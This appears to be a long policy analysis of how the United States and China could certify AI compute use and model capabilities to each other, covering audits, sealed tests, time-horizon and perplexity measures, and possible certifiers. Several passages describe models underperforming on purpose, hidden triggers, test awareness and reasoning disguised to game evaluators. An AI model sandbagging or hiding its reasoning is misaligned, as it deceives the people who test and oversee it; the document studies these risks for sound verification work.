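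The logs are far more sensitive than the report. They link named employees to jobs, code and data, and show when each job ran. A spy on the auditor's staff could use them to work out whom to recruit and which data to corrupt. The logs in Dean and Larsen's proposal don't need to record where each chip is, but an auditor who checks the total stock of chips would probably have to find out. The company could keep the logs on its own computers and let the auditor take away only the results, as Iran does with its most sensitive drawings.

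### Why a share is not a distance

To judge how much computing power a company uses for research, a rival government needs to know how many chips the company has as well as the share it uses for research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If China had 1 unit and used 66 percent of it for capability research, it would use 0.66 units. At a share of 20 percent, the United States would use 1.8 of its 9 units, almost three times as much. It would have to cut its share to about 7 percent to match China.

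Research speed rises more slowly than computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. That gain in speed is roughly the square root of the gain in computing power. By the same rule, a company that cut its research share from 66 to 20 percent would still work at about 55 percent of its former speed. The rule is only a rough guide, but it suggests that research slows by less than the drop in the published share.

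Fleets also grow. If a company kept its research share at 20 percent while its fleet became 3.3 times as large, its research would use as much computing power as 66 percent of the original fleet.

A limit on the amount of computing power would solve this problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total computing power that companies use for research. An auditor could certify that a company stayed below such a cap without revealing the size of its fleet. Publishing the company's total computing power and the share used for research would show a rival how much it could redirect to research in an emergency. But to certify a whole country, an auditor would have to add up the research at every company and government laboratory. If five of six equally sized companies each used 20 percent of their computing power for research and the sixth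 refused to report, the combined share could be anywhere from 17 to 33 percent.

Even a perfectly accurate total would cover only current research, and a company might already be just below the threshold when it slowed down. Lifland also warns about a "software overhang", in which companies postpone training runs but keep improving their methods. The unused improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumed, or a rival could steal them in the meantime.

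The quality of the AI systems doing the research also matters, because a better model can get more research out of the same chips. One alternative to a cap is a deployment lag, which would bar companies from using a model for AI research until it is a certain number of months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as equal to or slightly better than lags, and favors combining the two if politics allows. A lag would also require an audit of computing power, since a company could otherwise run its newest model on hidden chips.

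### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Some leading AI companies have already agreed to hire outside auditors, though for a different purpose. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which own some of the world's largest data centers, did not sign.

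*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they tend to hack other systems. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

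On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The audit could therefore start a month before those standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies have no deadline for the audit to finish.

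Almost anyone could be the auditor, because the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on an audit so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs an audit firm that sells this kind of work and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open. Another auditor also asked for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to stop careless competitors from undercutting firms that do the job properly.

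Auditors need good tests as well as rules about independence. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Audits of computing power have an advantage here because a new model doesn't change what a chip-hour is.

The auditors' access will depend largely on their agreements with the companies. To assess the controls, they would probably need test results, monitoring records and accounts of past incidents. They might never need to know how many chips a company owns or how it divides them, because none of the four layers covers the use of computing power. A company could pass its audit while using 90 percent of its chips for capability research.

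The company hires the auditors, who answer to its board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Basu also notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations, which could eventually give the government a stronger role.

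None of the four layers sends anything to a foreign government. If a company published a favorable audit, officials in Beijing could learn from it only that an auditor chosen by the company was satisfied with its safety controls, not how close the company was to a threshold. The same auditors could also check the computing reports that Lifland, Dean and Larsen propose, but companies would have to let them inspect logs and stocks of chips, and Washington would probably want a say in what the auditors could tell Beijing.

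## Certifying what a model can do

An audit of computing power doesn't show how good a model is, so somebody has to test the model or examine the developer's own tests. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, has done both. Its work on Anthropic is the closest thing yet to an outsider judging confidential evidence about AI and publishing a coarse claim based on it.

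### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's first review of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers never intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

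Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

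A certificate with only the words "low risk" would have left all of this out. A state relying on the certificate would want to know why the risk is low, because if the only reason is that the models are weak, the risk will rise as they improve.

Readers have to trust METR about the withheld examples, and METR had to trust Anthropic about the rest of the internal report. Such trust can be misplaced. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected that report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

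METR has since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

The first results, published on November 5, were METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose where redactions mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information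 that could help other AI developers. A state whose AI program was being certified would also have to worry about information that could help saboteurs.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but should see enough evidence to form their own views on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. A certificate between rivals can't meet this standard because it is meant to withhold the evidence, so its claim must be simple enough that little depends on the certifier's judgment.

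### A true claim of "less than two"

Even a simple claim can mislead. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described AI's speedup of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

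A device that turned green below 2 would show the same light for 1.97 as for 1.1. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Three bands would have been more informative. If the middle band ran from 1.5 to 2.5, a result of 1.97 would warn the relying state that the program was close to the threshold, without disclosing the exact figure.

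### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

METR's staff saw a great deal inside Anthropic, but a sealed test would let a certifier learn less. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) because anyone who copied them would have the model, while the certifier wants to keep the questions from the developer, who could train the model to answer them.

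A secure enclave, the protected part of a processor described earlier, could keep both secret:

1. The two sides read and approve a program that loads the model, asks the questions and grades the answers.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the certifier encrypts the questions.
3. The enclave produces an attestation that it is running the approved program. Each side checks it and then sends the enclave the key to its own file.
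4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, along with a hash of the weights that identifies the model.

The most relevant trial so far involved Google's Gemini and AVERI, an AI auditing institute. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the design, which Google and AVERI set out in a joint technical report in August 2026. Google never saw the test questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. Google could black out agreed parts of its code, while attestation showed what the hardware was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report, which mostly covered the quality of the answers and included a few small-scale measurements.

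Nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so the trial provides evidence about the method but almost none about the model. The method still required some trust in Google, which may be acceptable for a voluntary audit, but a rival government would not want to rely on the company it was checking.

AVERI's approach gives the tester all the model's answers. The answers to a 1,000-question test, at 1,000 words each, would fill about 6 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters is about 2 terabytes, so the answers could not contain a copy of it, though they could help someone train an imitation. Grading the answers inside the enclave would avoid releasing them. But a program can grade only questions with clear right and wrong answers, and nobody outside could check whether it had graded them sensibly.

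The enclave would still have to withstand a government with physical access to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confirming that the developer has supplied the right model by checking that the code and weights in the enclave match those used in training or deployment. But it warns that even with secure chips and the right model, many important properties may be hard to verify, because the science of testing AI is still young.

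METR's other pilot protected secrets by restricting what METR could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no control over its conclusions. Two governments could copy this arrangement sooner than they could build a trustworthy enclave, but the evaluators would learn far more than they would through an enclave.

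### Measuring ability in hours

To state how far a model is from a threshold, the two governments need a scale. METR's best-known one is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined as the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measured length by how long people with relevant expertise usually take. The method fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

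p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is 100 hours, the model would succeed at 80 percent of 25-hour tasks, 50 percent of 100-hour tasks and 20 percent of 400-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

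A time horizon is easy to explain and is naturally measured in hours. A threshold of 400 hours, for example, would mean ten weeks of full-time work. But the tasks used to measure it are mostly in software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a recent acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A government worried about weapons design or military planning would want other tests as well.

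Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius. Going from 100 hours to 200 may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than from one hour to two. Two governments could still agree on a threshold of 400 hours, but being "two doublings below" the threshold might not mean the same thing at 400 hours as at 4.

The scale is also running out of hard enough tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that its set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Longer tasks take a lot of work to calibrate. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 400 hours would require 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Even with 50 tasks, chance can still change the result. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent would have about a 20 percent chance of scoring below half and being wrongly judged below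 the threshold.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Perplexity avoids the need to time people. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model remains on text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Lower perplexity is better. The exponent is the pretraining loss, which contains the same information.

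On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published the company's own record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he accepts that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He proposes that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

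Perplexity would suit a sealed test because the certifier could keep the text secret, the enclave would only need to add up probabilities, and nobody would have to grade an answer. Perplexity also reflects improvements that a count of operations misses, because a developer with better algorithms gets a lower perplexity from the same computing power.

The two governments would have to agree on how to split the text. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.5 for both. Differences in the training data are harder to correct for.

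A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Perplexity can therefore miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

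Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks as a limit. It misses gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or format the test. And a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures, which compare loss with an index of overall capability:

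| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against using perplexity as a scale. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

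Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among models that anyone can download, those at a fixed perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for secret models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

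Perplexity is still useful alongside a count of operations, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate on its own. Anthropic suggests combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each added measure makes it harder to cheat on the certification, but it is also one more thing the two governments could disagree about.

### When a low score proves little

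A certificate of distance from a threshold has to establish that a state's models can't do something. This is much harder than using a test to prove that a model can do something, because a model may score low for reasons other than inability.

The state may have a stronger model than the one tested. AI companies regularly use models they haven't released. Anthropic's August report covered one called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and OpenAI's perplexity chart includes an internal model better than any it had released. If Cankaya's sealed room re-ran samples of a data center's work, it could use the hash from a sealed test to check that the models in use were ones the certifier had tested. This would not detect a model stored unused on a disk or run at a hidden site.

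The testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. It may do much better with the right tools, instructions or extra training, and the state's own engineers will usually know how to get the best from it. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. The model with a 100-hour horizon succeeds at one in five 400-hour tasks. If its owner ran ten copies on such a task and their successes were independent, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The owner would still have to recognize the right answer, but that is often easy for software tasks.

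Looking at how the developer uses its own model can help catch missed abilities. For its pilot, METR surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. But METR had thought that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge AI's effects on their work accurately. In a government program, staff might also have orders about what to answer.

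Finally, the model may underperform on purpose. Its developer could train it to do badly unless the instructions contained a secret phrase, and a sealed test would accurately record the bad answers. A model might also recognize a test and hold back without being told to. Among the limitations in its report, Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities, or notice tests more often, than the company believes.

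When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it checked whether the model was strategically underperforming. It used AI to read the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that this was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same method exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading, and its answers increased METR's confidence.

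These methods worked with a cooperative developer. When METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it said its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. A state that wanted to hide a dangerous model would try to game any review of it. The state's answers to a checklist would be weak evidence, and it could train the model to write innocent-looking reasoning.

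### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 400 hours and a sealed test correctly measures a state's best model at 100 hours. The program is then two doublings below the threshold. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, the program will reach the threshold in 7.2 months. A certificate that lasts three months would expire when the horizon was about 178 hours, 4.2 months before the program reached the threshold.

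The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR estimated it at about 6.5 months since 2019 and about 4.3 months since 2023.

| Doubling time | Time to cover two doublings | Left after a three-month certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 months (METR, since 2019) | 13 months | 10 months |
| 4.3 months (METR, since 2023) | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 7.2 months | 4.2 months |
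| 1.8 months (invented) | 3.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.5 months (invented) | 3 months | Nothing |

The calculation assumes steady growth. If AI began to speed up its own development just after the certifier signed, and the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the relying state would have less than three weeks left when the certificate expired. Progress also comes in jumps, because a developer may replace its best model only every few months. And METR's rate is for the best public models, so a program that lags behind them could advance much faster by copying published methods, or almost at once by stealing a stronger model.

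The evidence may already be old when the certificate takes effect. METR's November review of Anthropic covered the models of July 15 and came out 113 days later, slightly more than one doubling time. If the certifier in this example took as long, the program would have 3.5 months left before the threshold on the day of signing and about two weeks at expiry. An automatic test could avoid most of that delay.

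The two governments could work backward from the warning they want. The number of doublings by which a model must fall short is

(certificate period + warning time) / doubling time + margin for error

A three-month certificate and three months' warning, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, plus one doubling as a margin for error, come to 2.7 doublings, so the model would have to test below about 63 hours to qualify. Monthly certificates would raise the limit to about 93 hours. If the governments kept the three-month certificate but planned for a doubling time of 1.8 months, the limit would fall to about 20 hours, and the best public models of November 2026 would already exceed it.

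## Who could certify, and what would still leak

The certifier has to run the tests, read the logs and sign the certificate, and will learn things that an attacker would like to know. A corrupt or infiltrated certifier could leak this information, which would hurt the state being certified, or sign a false claim, which would hurt the state relying on the certificate.

| Case | Claim | Who sees the detail | What the relying state learns | If the certifier is compromised |
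| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material remains in peaceful use | IAEA staff, and the Board when it is worried | A yearly sentence, or a long report on a suspect state | Plant layouts and stock records reach an attacker |
| UN and chemical weapons inspectors | A site holds no banned weapons | Inspectors, who in Iraq were often on loan from governments | General findings | Inspection files help to choose bombing targets |
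| Sealed list of sites | The list has not changed | The relying state, one site at a time | Every site it opens | There is no certifier, but a broken hash function could expose the list |
| Warhead test | An object matches a real warhead or passes a limit | A sealed device, or nobody | A green or red light | The device passes fakes or leaks the design |
| Network taps and sealed room | No training above X | Computers in the room, while guards see the building | The agreed result and a stream of codes | Model files leak, or a guard describes the site |
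| Chips and mathematical proofs | Declared work stayed below a limit | The chips, or only their owner | A signed report or a proof | The chip maker forges reports or spies on the owner |
| Audited computing reports | The share of computing power used for research | The auditor | A few percentages | Logs reveal staff, jobs and dates |
| Capability tests | The tested model falls below a limit | An evaluator or a secure enclave | A score or a band | A dangerous model passes, or its weights leak |

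If people do the checking, the information most likely to leak is about buildings and staff. If machines do it, leaked model files and forged results are more likely, and people still have to install and guard the machines.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. An agency, a secretariat or an auditor would mostly provide oversight. Zero-knowledge proofs are proof-based, and taps and sealed rooms are infrastructure-based. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published the paper on November 24. The paper's twelve authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong.

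Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary, and the earlier cases support that view. A proof can't show that its inputs are true, and an inspector can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation, then examines how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity, but doesn't recommend one over the others. Finding arrangements both countries would accept, it says, will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and industry.

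### An international agency

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor the rules governments set for their own AI companies. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, would rather create a new agency than give the IAEA extra work. They would model its institutions on the chemical weapons inspectorate and add a permanent monitoring network like the 337-facility network that detects nuclear tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give the job to a network of national AI safety institutes with the power to pause development.

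Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their case partly on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time, while treaties between two states did so only 5 percent of the time and otherwise had the parties inspect each other. These figures are a good precedent for using institutional inspectors in a worldwide AI treaty, but a better precedent for mutual inspection if the certificate is only between the United States and China. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that institutional inspectors play a disproportionate role between adversaries, which suggests that adversaries care about an institution's credibility. However, these studies count the arrangements governments accepted, which may not have worked.

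An agency would struggle to hire experts. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The chemical weapons inspectorate also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. Governments could afford to pay more. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 0.01 percent of the trillion dollars that some analysts expect the largest cloud companies to invest annually by 2027. The harder part would be persuading member states to pay inspectors several times what their own ministers earn.

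The agency would also be vulnerable to the pressure that removed José Bustani and the kind of spying that gave Iran the IAEA's confidential papers. More basically, members may not dare to accuse a great power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron, and here the suspect would itself be a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This is reasonable, but the triggers would need data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, which would give the agency a good start on a target list for every member.

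### A neutral state

A neutral government could issue the certificate, or it could just host the people and machines that do. Hosting is the more modest role and has better-known supporters. Harack and colleagues want a neutral country to host the building where computers test each state's records. In the warhead work, Norway showed that a state without nuclear weapons can help develop a test for a nuclear-armed one.

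Most neutral countries have few people who have trained a frontier model, so they would have to borrow experts from companies in the United States or China, or spend years training their own. A country such as Switzerland or Singapore also trades heavily with both powers, and either could threaten that trade if it disliked a result. The neutral country's counterintelligence service would also have to protect the certification site from two of the world's most capable spy agencies.

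Local law poses another difficulty. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even close allies may be able to compel companies to disclose data or alter operations. The warning is about American data centers abroad, but a neutral test site would have the same problem. The site could also become a target if either side stopped believing it was neutral. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Iranian state media claimed that the one in Bahrain supported American military and intelligence operations.

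The best reply is to ask less of the host. It could provide land, guards and visas while the two powers supply the equipment and inspectors. If the computers delete each record after testing it, anyone who seized the building would gain little. But the host would be contributing mainly its territory, and the two powers would still have to agree on everything else.

### A joint US-Chinese secretariat

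Daley imagines the two governments jointly running a technical secretariat. It would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if something looked wrong. The two governments would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. They would also need cooperation from other countries that host chips or rent out computing power.

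The secretariat could draw on the United States and China, the only two countries with large numbers of people who build frontier AI. It would also suit the diplomacy better than a worldwide treaty. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold AI talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The American think tank IFP recommends using the talks to prepare verification measures. An alert system is much less demanding than a certificate, since each government reports only what it chooses to, but it would create offices and contacts that the secretariat could use.

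The obvious objection is that this certifier isn't really a third party, since half its staff would work for the relying state. An American official who learned where a Chinese training run was taking place could tell Washington. Swearing the staff to secrecy would not help much, given what happened in Iraq.

Daley's reply is a design requirement called filterability. The secretariat's equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the secretariat collected, kept and disclosed. If the American official receives only a signed total for all Chinese sites, the official has no location to pass on. Daley admits that whether this would work for frontier computing against a hostile state is still conjecture.

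A joint body can also deadlock. It could issue a certificate only if both halves sign, so that a dispute produces no certificate and neither side can force a false one through. But the relying state could then refuse to sign to extract concessions on something else. The two governments could limit this by requiring any half that refuses to state which agreed test failed.

### Private auditors

Auditors would be the quickest to start. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be in place within about a year. They suggest that accredited third-party auditors, the exporters or the US Commerce Department could do the checking, and think the methods could also help monitor an international agreement. The idea has support in China too. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs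 proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies center, favors replicable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records that aren't held only by the developer.

Private firms can pay market salaries and hire people straight from AI companies. Rival AI companies could also check each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Having rivals do the checking would solve the problem of expertise, but outsiders need the least help examining public models.

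The usual objection is that companies would pay their own certifiers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers, tries to limit such conflicts by requiring its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but some still worry that the public governors gradually acquire conflicts of their own.

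For a certificate between states, both governments could solve the payment problem fairly simply by paying into a shared fund, accrediting one firm each, and requiring both firms' signatures. The greater difficulty, which the Council on Foreign Relations also raises, is that an audit of frontier AI might produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. An American firm that audited Chinese laboratories would have to answer to American courts and intelligence agencies, so China would have little reason to believe its promises of secrecy. Private auditors are therefore better suited to checking companies at home than to certifying one rival to another.

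### Equipment that each side builds and checks

Cankaya's design gives each state its own computers and releases a result only when they agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops one part of this approach, a gateway that captures and processes a cluster's traffic for later checking. Each state's own engineers supply the expertise. Bribes and trade threats don't work on equipment such as a fiber splitter, but a spy could still tamper with it in a factory or during installation.

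No one has shown that such equipment works across a national fleet. Daley objects that even if it did, people would still have to decide how much remaining risk a government should accept and who should judge ambiguous evidence. A well-designed zero-knowledge proof can limit what it reveals, but it can't settle those questions. If two clusters in a sealed room produce different results, people have to work out whether a chip failed or a state cheated.

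Supporters can answer that the equipment leaves people far fewer questions to settle. A committee that meets over three unexplained faults a year needs much less access than one that reads every log. The equipment could also be improved without changing the institution around it. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya proposes repeating the computations for now and expects zero-knowledge proofs to replace this method if they ever become practical.

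The best of these options for a certificate between the United States and China is probably a small joint secretariat with equipment that each side has built and checked. The equipment would reduce what the staff have to see, and the secretariat would deal with any faults. An agency makes more sense for other countries that host chips, because the two powers could hardly inspect all of those countries jointly.

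### Why verification problems compound

Even a well-designed secretariat could face demands for ever more access. Daley argues that in AI, solving one of the familiar problems of verification can make another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what its rival can see. This leaves the rival less certain, and its politicians use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more access, which revives the fear of spying.

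Suppose, with invented numbers, that hourly power readings from each site would catch a secret training run 95 percent of the time. The certified state thinks hourly readings would show when its most important runs begin, so it offers monthly totals, which would catch only 70 percent. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then insist on 99 percent, which even hourly readings couldn't achieve, so negotiators have to ask for inspectors as well.

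The test ban debate shows how opponents of an agreement can use a real technical problem against it. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew exactly how well this would work, since it depended on the geology and on whether the builders could hide the digging. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history, says opponents could emphasize the assumptions most favorable to a cheat and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with any new method of splitting a training run between sites.

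Better AI could detect a hidden run from weaker evidence, but it could also extract more secrets from the data that a state had agreed to share. A series of harmless-looking totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The certified state also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same data in five years, with better tools.

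Daley's argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is or that it always dominates. Some designs improve detection without revealing more. In Cankaya's sealed room, increasing the sample from 300 records to 3,000 makes cheating much riskier while the published result stays the same. Governments can also accept less than certainty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that cheating only has to be detectable enough, with serious enough consequences, to make compliance the better choice. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments can achieve this without trusting each other.

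Daley recommends testing the equipment together before anyone takes a firm negotiating position. The testers would measure what it detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. They would publish the range of uncertainty, but not details that would help someone cheat. Scientists did something similar for the test ban, but it took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with national or unofficial exercises.

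### What repeated answers reveal

An honest certifier with perfect equipment would still leak something, because the certificate itself carries information. Suppose a rival knows only that a state has fewer than 3.2 million AI chips, and may ask yes-or-no questions with any cut-off it likes. It asks whether the state has more than 1.6 million. If the answer is no, it asks about 800,000, and so on. Each answer halves the range:

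| Answers | Width of the remaining range |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,200,000 chips |
| 1 | 1,600,000 |
| 2 | 800,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 |
| 10 | About 3,100 |

If each answer halves the range, five answers narrow it to one thirty-second of its original width. This works for any quantity, including the size of a training run or the score of a model. The certifier can prevent such a search by fixing the cut-offs when the agreement begins. With three fixed cut-offs, the rival can learn only which of four bands the state is in, and it learns nothing more by asking again unless the state moves to another band.

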